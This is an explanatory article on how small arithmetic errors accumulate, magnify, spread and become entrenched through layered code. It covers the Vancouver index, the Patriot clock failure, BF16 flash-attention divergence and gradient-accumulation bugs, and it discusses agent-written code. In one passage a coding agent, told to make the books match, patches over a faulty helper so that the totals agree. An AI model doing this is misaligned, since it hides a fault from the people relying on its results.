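# How small errors compound through layered machine-written code libraries

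## What does it mean for an error to compound through layers of code?

Programmers seldom write a program from scratch. They call existing routines to sort a list, read a date or compute a square root, and those routines call others, so a finished application rests on many layers of code. A mistake in a low layer can change the results of programs whose developers have never looked at the faulty line. People often say that such mistakes "compound", a word from banking, where interest earns further interest. In software, the word covers several processes that grow at different rates and stop for different reasons. These differences have begun to matter more since coding agents (AI models that write, run and edit code over many steps with little human input) took over much of the writing, including the lower layers that other code depends on.

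### A stack of three layers

A small company might have three layers of code. At the bottom is a helper, a routine of a few lines that takes an amount of money and returns it in whole cents. Above it is an accounting library, a collection of routines for other programs to call. The library calculates sales tax, enters each transaction in a ledger and adds up the totals, calling the helper whenever it needs an amount in cents. At the top, a forecasting program uses the totals to project the company's profit.

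A dependency is code that a program needs to run. The forecasting program depends on the accounting library, which depends on the helper. The forecasting program therefore needs the helper too, although its code never refers to the helper and its author may not know the helper exists. Programmers call a program's dependencies upstream and the code that depends on the program downstream.

The interface contract holds the layers together. It covers what callers can expect of a routine's inputs, outputs, units and accuracy. Part of the contract is documented and the rest is assumed. Suppose the helper's entire documentation is "converts an amount to whole cents". That doesn't specify whether $1.649175 becomes $1.65 or $1.64, how to round an amount exactly halfway between two cents, how to handle refunds (which enter as negative numbers), or even whether the result is in dollars or cents. Whoever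 writes the accounting library has to guess at each of these, and two careful programmers can guess differently.

Suppose the helper drops everything after the second decimal place, but the code that calls it relies on rounding to the nearest cent. Sales tax of 8.25% on a $19.99 purchase comes to $1.649175, and the helper returns $1.64 instead of $1.65. The mistake in the code is a fault, whether or not it ever has a visible effect. A failure is a wrong result that a user or a calling program can observe. If a shop prices everything in whole cents and charges no tax, the helper never receives a fraction of a cent, so the fault can remain for years without causing a failure. Later code can also hide a wrong value. If the forecasting program prints profit to the nearest thousand dollars, a missing cent will almost never change the printed figure.

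A result can be wrong even when no single line of code is faulty. If the helper correctly rounds $3.4967 to $3.50, and the forecasting program then correctly rounds $3.50 to $4, the result is a dollar too high, because the original amount rounds to $3. Each layer does what its author intended, so a reviewer who reads either file alone will find nothing to correct. The mistake is in how the layers fit together, because nobody specified whether the helper should return rounded or exact amounts.

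### Half a cent, a million times

The accounting library calls the helper for each of the company's 1,000,000 transactions, and each call can drop a fraction of a cent. If the fractions are spread evenly between zero and one cent, the average loss is half a cent. The losses all go in the same direction, so they add up to about $5,000 (1,000,000 × $0.005).

When amounts are rounded to the nearest cent, each can still be off by as much as half a cent, but it is too high about as often as too low, so most of the errors cancel. The typical size of one error (its standard deviation) is 0.289 cents, which is one cent divided by the square root of 12. When errors are independent, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the total of 1,000,000 amounts is typically off by 1,000 times 0.289 cents, or $2.89.

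An error that tends in one direction, so that repetition adds it up, is a bias. An error that varies in direction, so that repetition partly cancels it, is noise. With few transactions the two are hard to tell apart by eye:

| Transactions | Average loss from cutting | Typical error from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.50 | $0.03 |
| 10,000 | $50 | $0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $2.89 |

After a hundred transactions the bias is about 17 times the noise, and after a million it is more than 1,700 times. A programmer who tests the library on a hundred sales and finds the total fifty cents short may well attribute it to rounding and not investigate.

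Whether cutting or rounding biases a total depends on the data as well as on the routine. Cutting moves every amount towards zero, so the company pays out slightly too little on refunds and collects slightly too little on sales. In a ledger with as many refunds as sales, of similar sizes, these errors largely cancel in the net total. Rounding, in turn, can produce a bias. If amounts come in tenths of a cent, one in ten may end exactly on the half-cent, and a helper that rounds every such tie up adds a twentieth of a cent per transaction on average, or $500 over a million transactions. The IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic deals with this by rounding ties to the even digit, so that about half go up and half go down. Repeated amounts can also cause a bias. If the million transactions are all the same $19.99 purchase, rounding the tax from $1.649175 to $1.65 adds $0.000825 each time.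 The total is then $825 too high, whereas independent errors would typically leave it off by about $2.89.

### Four processes under one word

*Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article about CodeRabbit's survey of AI-written code, warns that an agent's mistakes "compound over the running time of the agent" and end up "baked into the code". CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, wrote and sponsored the article. The description is fair, but it combines at least two processes, and elsewhere "compounding" refers to two more.

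Errors accumulate when the same small error occurs on call after call and the errors add up. This does real harm only over a great many calls, and only if the errors tend somewhat in one direction. Random errors do little harm this way.

Magnification requires only one wrong value and later arithmetic that enlarges the error. Suppose the company's true revenue is $40,000,000 and its costs are $39,900,000. The missing $5,000 is only 0.0125% of revenue, which seems negligible. But when the forecasting program subtracts costs from revenue, it reports a profit of $95,000 instead of $100,000, which is 5% too low. The relative error is now 400 times larger, though the dollar error is still $5,000. (The next section gives the general form of that factor, the condition number.) Then the program extrapolates. If last year's books, from before the company adopted the helper, show a profit of $100,000,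 the program computes a decline of 5% a year. Ten more years at that rate reduce the projected profit to about $57,000, even though the business has not changed. Other arithmetic reduces errors. If the program had reported only total revenue, rounded to the nearest million, the $5,000 error would have disappeared.

Spread is the number of programs an error affects. The company's payroll, invoicing and tax software may all call the same helper, and so may software at other companies if the helper's author has published it. This produces more wrong results without necessarily making any one of them more wrong. Checking one of these programs against another will not reveal the fault, because both contain the same error. Sharing code also makes the error easier to fix, since correcting one line upstream repairs every program that takes the new version.

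The last process, entrenchment, involves decisions more than arithmetic. An accountant notices that the ledger falls short of the bank balance by about half a cent per sale. An engineer, or a coding agent told to make the books match, adds half a cent per transaction inside the accounting library. The totals now agree almost exactly, but the helper is still faulty and the accounting library now relies on the fault. Repairing the helper later will therefore put the books off by $5,000 in the other direction. If the ledger has stored only whole cents, the exact amounts may also be unrecoverable.

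These processes can occur together, as they do in this company, but none implies the others. A fault can spread to a thousand programs without harming any of them, and a single caller can magnify a value that no other program uses. Evidence for one process is therefore weak evidence for another. The following sections test each process against cases with measured outcomes.

### Why the question matters now

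Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), discloses how much of the company's code agents write. Drawing on the prospectus, Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing it line by line. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers the amended prospectus of early November, reports that the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the three months to September 30 was over 45 times the 2024 average.

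Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase passed 80% in May, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025. The essay also puts the typical engineer's output in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the 2024 level. That figure is for code merged by a typical engineer, while the figure of 45 is an average of code contributed, so the jump from eight to 45 may partly reflect the different measures.

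None of these figures measures the quality of the code. As Montoro pointed out, Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus, and it could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also does not say how much generated code goes into use without human editing. In its June essay, Anthropic called lines of code an imperfect measure and said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Volume still matters here because if an engineer oversees 45 times as much code, the rate of faults per line has to fall to a forty-fifth of what it was just to keep the number of new faults per day from rising.

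Where in the stack the agents work matters at least as much. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports a talk in which Katelyn Lesse, who leads platform engineering at Anthropic, said that Claude writes all of the team's code. The team is responsible for core services, developer tools and product infrastructure, so much other software depends on its code. Its engineers still handle design and verification. When they moved a large codebase from Python to Rust, they devised the checks that the result had to pass and left most of the detailed work to agents. Agents on the team also repair tests without human intervention, and the company is considering how far to let them change the codebase directly.

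Meanwhile, people understand less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of that product's code and that, by the team's own account, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. The half-cent correction in the accounting library is safe only as long as somebody remembers why it is there, or has written the reason down where the next agent will read it. Testing is under strain too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic building and testing of each change) reports that the company's volume of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months, and that it patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. Selecting tests is delicate in layered code because a change to a low-level helper can require testing everything downstream.

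Evidence on whether agents make more mistakes than people is mixed and goes out of date quickly. CodeRabbit scanned 470 public repositories, used traces such as commit messages to sort the proposed changes into AI-assisted and human, and found about 1.7 times as many bugs in the AI-assisted ones. Logic and correctness errors, which include the helper's fault, were 75% more common. CodeRabbit has an obvious interest in that result, and it published the figures in January 2026, several generations of models ago. At Anthropic, which has an interest of its own, many of the staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by June 2026. Anthropic also found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. These findings all concern bugs at the point where they enter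 the code or cause an incident. They don't measure what happens after a routine passes a wrong value to its callers.

Most of the cases in which someone has traced an error through layers of code involve software that people wrote. It can take years to notice that a published result is wrong, trace it back to the line responsible, and establish how much else that line affected. Agents have been writing most of the code, even at Anthropic, for much less time than that. Some lessons from the older cases apply directly to agent-written code because the arithmetic is the same. Half a cent lost a million times is $5,000 whoever wrote the line, and a subtraction magnifies an error in the same way in any program. It is harder to infer from those cases how often agents make mistakes of this kind, whether separate agents tend to make the same ones, and whether anyone reads the code closely enough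 to notice. Experiments on agents that extend their own code, or that build on libraries written by other agents, date only from 2025 and 2026. Where those experiments provide no evidence, any claim about agent-written libraries has to rest on an argument that the conditions behind the older failure are also present in the newer code.

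## When does a small numerical error grow, and when does it cancel?

Even correct code can produce small errors, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number. Since the 1940s, mathematicians have studied how these rounding errors move through a calculation. Most of their findings apply to any small relative error that one routine passes to the next, including one caused by a bug.

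### Rounding and the condition number

A floating-point number is a whole number with a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of a base, which is nearly always 2. The format resembles scientific notation, where 3.14 × 10⁵ and 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ have the same three digits but very different sizes. Large and small numbers have the same number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) gives the example of a toy system with three binary digits, where the numbers from 1 to 2 are 0.25 apart and those from 4 to 8 are 1 apart.

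When a result falls between two numbers the computer can represent, the computer normally rounds it to the nearer one. The largest relative error this can cause (the error as a fraction of the true value) is the unit roundoff, u. *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Higham's textbook, gives u as about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, which uses 64. The same limit applies to each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, so the computed result equals the exact one times 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u.

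Numerical analysts measure the error of a computed answer in two ways. Suppose a routine returns 1.4142 as the square root of 2. The forward error is the relative difference between that and the true answer, 1.41421356…, which is about 0.00096%. The backward error is the relative change in the input that would make the returned answer exactly right. Since 1.4142 is the exact square root of 1.99996164, the backward error is about 0.0019%, twice the forward error.

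The condition number is the factor by which a computation can magnify a small relative error in its input. For a function f of one number x, it equals |x f′(x) / f(x)|, where f′ is the derivative. *Problems and conditioning*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists common values: 1 for multiplying by a constant and 2 for squaring. Setting the power to ½ gives ½ for a square root. For adding a constant c, the condition number is |x| / |x + c|, which becomes very large when x and c nearly cancel. Such a near-cancellation produced the factor of 400 when the forecasting program subtracted costs from revenue.

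Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. The square root above fits this rule exactly, with a condition number of ½. The author of a routine can reduce its backward error by writing better code, but can't change the condition number, which is a property of the problem. If a caller's data are accurate to only three digits, reducing a routine's backward error below 10⁻¹⁰ won't make the result usefully more accurate.

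### Five layers

In a stack, each layer magnifies or shrinks the error it receives and then adds an error of its own. Let Eₖ be the relative error that leaves layer k, counting from the bottom, eₖ the error that layer k adds, and κₖ its condition number. Then, to a first approximation,

Eₖ = κₖEₖ₋₁ + eₖ

The approximation leaves out products of errors, which are negligible while the errors are small. Starting from an exact input and applying the rule five times gives

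E₅ = e₅ + κ₅e₄ + κ₅κ₄e₃ + κ₅κ₄κ₃e₂ + κ₅κ₄κ₃κ₂e₁

The total error is the sum of each layer's own error multiplied by the condition numbers of all the layers above it. If each of five layers adds the same error e and doubles the error it receives from the layer below, the total is 16e + 8e + 4e + 2e + e = 31e. If each layer halves the error it receives, the total is about 1.94e. These are worst cases, since errors of opposite sign would partly cancel.

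| Layers | Each layer halves the error | Each layer passes it on unchanged | Each layer doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.94e | 5e | 31e |
| 10 | 2.00e | 10e | 1,023e |
| 20 | 2.00e | 20e | 1,048,575e |

The number of layers matters much less than what each layer does to the error. Twenty halving layers produce barely more error than five. The lowest layer also doesn't always deserve the most attention. In the five-layer doubling chain, the bottom layer contributes 16e of the 31e total, but in the five-layer halving chain it contributes about 3% of the total and the top layer contributes more than half.

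The size of e matters too. With double-precision rounding, a result can still have nine or ten correct digits after 20 layers that each double the error. If each layer instead adds an error of one part in ten thousand, as a careless unit conversion easily could, the result has no reliable digits after 14 layers.

The rule implies that a program built from accurate routines can still be inaccurate. For example, one routine might add 1 to a number and the next subtract 1. If the input is 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, the first routine rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 and the second returns 0, an error of 100%. Both routines are as accurate as the format allows, and the whole task has a condition number of 1 because its exact result is its input. But the second routine has a condition number of 10¹⁶ at 1 + 10⁻¹⁶, so it magnifies the first routine's rounding error.

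Beltrán, Noferini and Vannieuwenhoven (2021), in *When can forward stable algorithms be composed stably?*, worked out when this cannot happen. A routine is forward stable if its forward error is never much larger than its condition number times u. They proved that the combination of two such routines is forward stable if its condition number is not much smaller than the product of the condition numbers of the parts (with 1 added to each), and if the condition number of each part behaves reasonably from one input to the next. Because these requirements concern only the mathematical functions, a library's author can replace one forward stable routine with another where they hold, and the combination stays stable.

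Beltrán and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a curve to data to show how stable steps can combine badly. One method decomposes the table of data directly. The other first multiplies the table by its own transpose, which squares the condition number, so that 10,000 becomes 100 million. In single precision, a condition number that large can leave no correct digits, even though each step is stable by itself. They remark that when stable routines combine safely seems to have received little attention, which is surprising because so much software is built by combining routines.

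### A variance of minus eight

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Algebraically, it is also the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The second formula is tempting because a program can add up the values and their squares as they arrive, without storing them. Here is what it gives for three sets of readings, with rounding to single precision after every operation:

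| Readings | True variance | Computed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 10,001, 10,002 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 10,003, 10,004, 10,005 | 0.667 | 8 |
| 10,008, 10,009, 10,010 | 0.667 | −8 |

The squares are close to 100 million, where single-precision numbers are 8 apart. The mean of the squares and the square of the mean are therefore both multiples of 8, and so is their difference, whatever the true variance is. The condition number of the subtraction is about 100 million divided by 0.667, or 150 million, and 150 million times u is about 9. Rounding one of the two quantities can therefore produce an error about nine times as large as the answer. A variance can't be negative, and a higher layer that takes the square root of −8 to get a standard deviation will receive "not a number", the standard's code for an invalid result. This makes the −8 easier to detect than the 8 in the second row, which looks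 like a valid variance.

*Floating Point Arithmetic* proves that when two floating-point numbers are close enough, the computer subtracts them without rounding. The error comes from rounding the squares earlier. Subtraction removes the large part the squares have in common, which leaves that error larger relative to the result. A programmer who checks the arithmetic line by line will find nothing wrong with the subtraction.

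If the program subtracts the mean first, the readings in every row become −1, 0 and 1, and the variance is correct. Switching to double precision also fixes this example, but the same error returns with larger numbers. Timestamps in seconds since 1970 are now about 1.8 billion, and for three timestamps one second apart, the one-pass formula is useless even in double precision.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) found that language models had more trouble recognising cancellation than most cruder errors. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.62 for cancellation and 0.83 for division by zero. A plausible reason is that a possible division by zero is often visible in the code, whereas cancellation depends on the sizes of the numbers when the program runs. The averages probably understate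 what current coding agents can do, because larger and newer models did better and the test included models as old as GPT-4o.

### A million roundings

A long sum is also a chain of layers, one for each addition. When all the terms are positive, no layer magnifies the error much. The total error then depends on whether the individual rounding errors tend to have the same sign and accumulate, or vary randomly in sign and partly cancel.

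In the worst case, all the rounding errors have the same sign and the largest possible relative size, u. The relative error after n operations is then about n × u, or more exactly (n × u) / (1 − n × u). For a million operations in single precision, that is about 0.06, or 6%. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical total is closer to √n × u, which is 0.00006, a thousand times smaller. The difference between the two estimates determines whether the theory is useful in half precision (16 bits), where u is about 0.0005. At that precision, the worst-case bound cannot guarantee even one correct digit for a sum of a thousand products, a calculation that machine-learning software does all the time.

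Numerical analysts used the square root as a rule of thumb for decades. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, gave the first rigorous justification for a wide class of algorithms. They assumed that rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero, but assumed nothing about the shape of their distribution. They then proved that the combined effect of n roundings stays within about λ√n × u with a probability of at least roughly 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). Setting the safety margin λ to 4 gives 99.93%. For an inner product, in which a program multiplies two lists term by term and adds the results, the bound must hold for every term at once, so λ has to be larger. For a million terms, λ = 6 gives a probability of about 97% and a bound of 0.00036, which is about 170 times smaller than the worst case.

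In Higham and Mary's experiments, even that margin was larger than necessary. With λ = 1, the bound failed once in 5,000 inner products of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the errors grew with the square root, as the theory predicts. For numbers between −1 and 1, the errors hardly grew at all. Higham and Mary also factorized 1,139 matrices from real applications. The bound failed for two of them with λ = 1 and held for all of them with λ = 2.26.

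Yet ordinary rounding is not random. The same two numbers always produce the same error, and an error early in a calculation affects the later ones. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes a later version of the analysis that assumes only that each error averages zero given the errors before it. This always holds for stochastic rounding, where the computer rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. For ordinary rounding, the bound remains a rule of thumb, though a good one. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which applies the analysis to testing code for graphics processors, reports that square-root growth matches observed errors far better than linear growth. But *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) cautions that the errors may not average zero in practice.

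Higham and Mary themselves found two situations in which the rule fails. One is a very long sum of positive numbers. When they computed an inner product of 100 million random terms in single precision, the error grew with the square root of the number of terms up to about a million, then much faster. In half precision, the faster growth starts at around 10,000 random terms. The running total is by then so large that many of the new terms are smaller than half the gap to the next available number. Adding such a term leaves the total unchanged, and these losses don't cancel because each one makes the total too small. For example, a single-precision counter that goes up by 1 stops at 16,777,216, because the next number in the format is 16,777,218.

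The other situation is constant data. If a program keeps adding the same number, each addition makes the same rounding error until the total passes the next power of two. A single-precision program that adds 0.1 a million times gets about 100,958 instead of 100,000. Once the total passes 32,768, rounding makes each addition increase it by 0.1015625, which is 1.6% too much. The final relative error of 0.0096 is 160 times the square-root estimate and about a sixth of the worst case. Programs often add constants, such as a fixed time step in a simulation or a flat fee.

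Truncation violates the assumption that errors average to zero, and a subtler rounding bias in attention code has disrupted the training of language models. Programmers can limit such errors with compensated summation, which carries the rounding error from each addition into the next, or at least expose them with interval arithmetic, which computes upper and lower bounds for each result.

### The Vancouver index

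The Vancouver Stock Exchange introduced a new index in 1982, starting at 1,000 points. Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, an unpublished one-page note, quotes the *Toronto Star* of November 29, 1983 on what happened next. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places and kept three, and its software cut off the last digit instead of rounding it. After 22 months, the index was 574.081 points below the 1,098.892 it should have shown. That puts it at 524.811, or 48% of its true value. (*The Software Horror Picture Show*, a university's list of software failures, gives 520.)

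Each truncation drops a digit from 0 to 9 in the fourth decimal place, so the average loss is 0.00045 points. A shortfall of 574 points requires about 1.28 million truncations, or roughly 2,900 per trading day if a month has 20 of them. This is consistent with the newspaper's report that the index often changed as many as 3,000 times a day. The paper's figure of 20 points lost per month is too low for the whole period, giving only 440 points in 22 months, but it matches the first year, after which the index stood at 725 instead of 960.

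Such losses can add up only if each new value is calculated from the truncated old one. If the exchange had recalculated the index from the share prices every time, the error would always have stayed below a thousandth of a point. Rounding instead of truncating would also have kept the error small, provided that ties went to the even digit. After 1.28 million such roundings, the index would typically have been off by about a third of a point. If ties had always been rounded up, as people learn at school, the index would have ended about 64 points too high.

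In chain-rule terms, each of the index's more than a million updates was a layer, and none of them magnified the error it received. The error still grew in direct proportion to the number of updates, because every update pushed the index down. Any single update would have passed a test that allowed an error of 0.001.

### The Patriot clock

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traces the failure to the system's clock. After the radar detects a missile, the software predicts where it will be next and looks only at that part of the sky, called the "range gate". The prediction requires the time in seconds, but the clock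 counts in whole tenths of a second, so the software has to convert the count to seconds.

One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) showed that the errors in GAO's table fit a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). Every converted time was therefore too short by the same proportion. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds.

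| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system loses its target after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The distances in GAO's table imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, the same document gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift is several times what it took to lose the target. Rounding 0.1 to the nearest available value, instead of cutting it off, would have reduced the clock error to a quarter.

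But as Skeel pointed out, this does not explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the software needs the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too short by one part in a million, so is their difference. The errors should therefore have cancelled, leaving a ten-second interval off by only about ten microseconds.

The errors didn't cancel because the programmers had updated only some of the time conversions. The Army had modified the 20-year-old software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and at least one modification added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not call it in all of them. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the difference contained the full error of a third of a second. Skeel attributes this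 account to "further inquiries" without naming a source, and GAO's report does not mention it. It is still the better explanation, because a uniform clock error would have been harmless.

Subtracting two times of around 360,000 seconds to find an interval of one second has a condition number of about 360,000. As long as both times carried the same relative error, the subtraction did not magnify it. Once one of them was correct, the subtraction turned an error of one part in a million in the other into an error of 34% in the interval. Using either the old routine or the new one everywhere would have been safe. The same failure can occur in a library whenever its author corrects a low-level routine and only some of the code above it switches to the new version.

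The Army had some warning. On February 11 the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. In the meantime the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it didn't specify how long, so the crews at Dhahran had no definite limit to follow. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. Army officials told GAO that they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The designers had built the Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, so a limit on running time was part of its interface contract from the start.

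## How do low-level numerical errors reach trained and deployed AI models?

Training a language model resembles calculating the Vancouver index in that each result is the starting point for the next. A model consists of millions or billions of numbers called weights. At every training step, the program measures how badly the model predicts some text (the loss), works out which way to change each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient) and changes the weights slightly. An error in the gradient therefore ends up in the weights. The next step starts from those weights, so any bias in the errors builds up over thousands of steps.

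Much of this arithmetic uses BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of single precision but only eight significant binary digits. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so unit roundoff is about 0.004.

### The flash attention failure

Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different places in a text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it scores other tokens for relevance and converts each score into a multiplier between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each token's list of values by that token's multiplier, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the multipliers. Flash attention, a widely used routine written by people, does this in blocks to avoid storing the full table of scores.

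For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2, a small language model, trained normally with flash attention in BF16 for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. Standard attention or 32-bit arithmetic prevented the failure but ran more slowly. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found the cause. They trained a GPT-2 with 12 layers (stages of the model's calculation, not layers of code) on text from the web. After one run failed, they reused its exact sequence of data batches in every later run, so differences in the data could not explain different outcomes.

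They then changed one part of the calculation at a time. Several of the changes involved delta, a number that flash attention computes for each token in the backward pass, the part of training that calculates gradients. To get delta, the program multiplies each feature of the attention output by its gradient and adds up the products.

| Change | Training |
|---|---|
| Process all the scores at once instead of in blocks (tiling) | Fails |
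| Use flash attention in layer 2 only | Fails |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 and flash attention elsewhere | Stable |
| Compute delta with an equivalent formula that doesn't use the stored output | Stable |
| Recompute the output in 32 bits for the backward pass | Stable |
| Compute the output in 32 bits for six of the attention heads | Stable |
| Multiply and add the values in 32 bits, without rounding the result to BF16 | Stable |

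Each layer runs 12 copies of the attention calculation, called attention heads, in parallel. The substitutions narrow the cause from a whole model to one rounding operation in a few heads of one layer.

### How unbiased rounding became biased

The error starts with multipliers of exactly 1. To keep the numbers manageable, the program subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, so the top token gets a multiplier of e⁰ = 1. In BF16, any multiplier above about 0.998 also rounds to 1, so tokens with nearly equal top scores can all get a multiplier of 1. In the feature Qiu and Yao examined most closely, the values were mostly negative. Multiplying by 1 leaves a value unchanged, so the program was adding negative BF16 numbers of similar size, along with many much smaller products that were also mostly negative.

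Adding two eight-digit binary numbers of similar size can produce a nine-digit sum. If the ninth digit is 1, the sum lies halfway between two BF16 numbers. Rounding such ties to the even digit would normally prevent a bias. But the program adds in 32 bits before rounding to BF16, so the sum also includes the small products. These products push the sum just past the halfway point, so it rounds away from zero every time.

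In Qiu and Yao's worked example, the sum is −4.70399, just past the halfway point of −4.703125, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. If the ninth binary digit had been 0, rounding would have removed only the small products, for an error of about +0.0009. If 0 and 1 were equally common in that position, the average error would be about −0.007. Rounding to the nearest number is unbiased only when the discarded digits are evenly spread, and here they cluster just past zero and just past halfway. Multipliers below 1 usually have varied digits, which spread out the digits of the products and remove the bias.

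The attention output is therefore slightly too negative. The gradient also tends to be negative in the features responsible for most of the error. Multiplying a negative error by a negative gradient gives a positive number, so delta comes out too high.

That still need not ruin the training. The error in delta enters the gradient of a weight matrix as a multiple of another matrix, which depends on the token. If these matrices differed enough, the errors would change different weights in different ways and partly cancel. Qiu and Yao found instead that they were nearly the same across tokens and training steps. They were also low-rank, which means that a few rows and columns are enough to construct them. Calling the common matrix R, the gradient error is approximately

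α × (sum of the errors in delta) × R

where α is a constant. Over 100 steps leading up to the failure, the running total of the delta errors was consistently positive. The updates therefore kept pushing the weights in the same direction until they grew abnormally large and the loss exploded. Ties for the top score became more common beforehand, so the failure may have fed itself, with larger weights producing more ties and more ties producing more bias.

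The fix takes a few lines of code. Subtracting any constant from all the scores leaves the exact result of attention unchanged, so the program can subtract a different one. When several tokens tie for a positive top score, the modified routine subtracts a multiple of that score, such as twice its value. A top score of 3 then gives a multiplier of e⁻³, or about 0.05, instead of 1. If the tied score is negative, the routine subtracts nothing. Subtracting the top score plus a small fixed amount would not work, because the multipliers would then all round in the same direction. With the change, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps, and a larger version for 100,000.

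Qiu and Yao intervened at several points in the chain, so their explanation rests on much more than correlation. Their experiment can't show how common the failure is, because they chose a sequence of batches that had already led to it. They cite earlier work in which roughly 10% of GPT-2 training runs diverged in pure BF16. They also found tied top scores and similar error matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, but did not show that its training would fail.

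### An average of averages

A library can also bias the gradient without any rounding. When a batch of training examples is too large for a GPU's memory, the library splits it into mini-batches and adds up their gradients before changing the weights. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, for example, uses four mini-batches of eight examples in place of one batch of 32.

Gradient accumulation should give the same result as training on one large batch, but in common training libraries it did not. *Bugs in LLM Training* (October 2024), published by the developers of one such library, Unsloth, described the error as universal and announced a fix. The libraries had calculated the average loss per token for each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the average over all 100 tokens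 is 1.2, but the average of the two averages is 2. Each token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. BestHub's *Why Gradient Accumulation Isn’t Always Equivalent to Large‑Batch Training for LLMs* explains that the correct method is to add up all the losses and divide once by the total number of tokens.

According to a summary on Plushcap, the problem was first identified in 2021, three years before it was fixed. People wrote these libraries. Each step looks correct by itself, as with the double rounding of $3.4967. The error probably survived partly because models still learned, whereas an exploding loss is hard to overlook.

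### Two programs with the same weights

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the gradients with another. Both programs use the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token. But they round differently, so the model is trained on answers that were slightly more or less likely than the training program calculates.

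The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the two programs' token probabilities differ by 0.1%, always in the same direction, their probabilities for an 8,000-token answer differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. If the direction varies at random, the typical difference is only about 9%.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch in BF16 grew with the length of the answer. Switching both the training and inference programs to FP16, the older half-precision format, made it about 24 times smaller. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16 but a much narrower range.

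One experiment tested the effect on training with 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could solve in 20% to 80% of its attempts. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on these problems. With BF16, a standard algorithm peaked at 73% in one human-written framework and 84% in another before performance collapsed. The only corrected algorithm that stayed stable in BF16 reached 95%, while training in FP16 reached 99%. Training in BF16 but generating answers in 32 bits also prevented the collapse, though it made generation take nearly three times as long.

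Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Before this training, the model scored 50.4% in BF16 and 50.6% in FP16 on a set of competition problems. The rounding differences barely affected the quality of the answers, but they had a large effect on a later program that compared two versions of the same probability.

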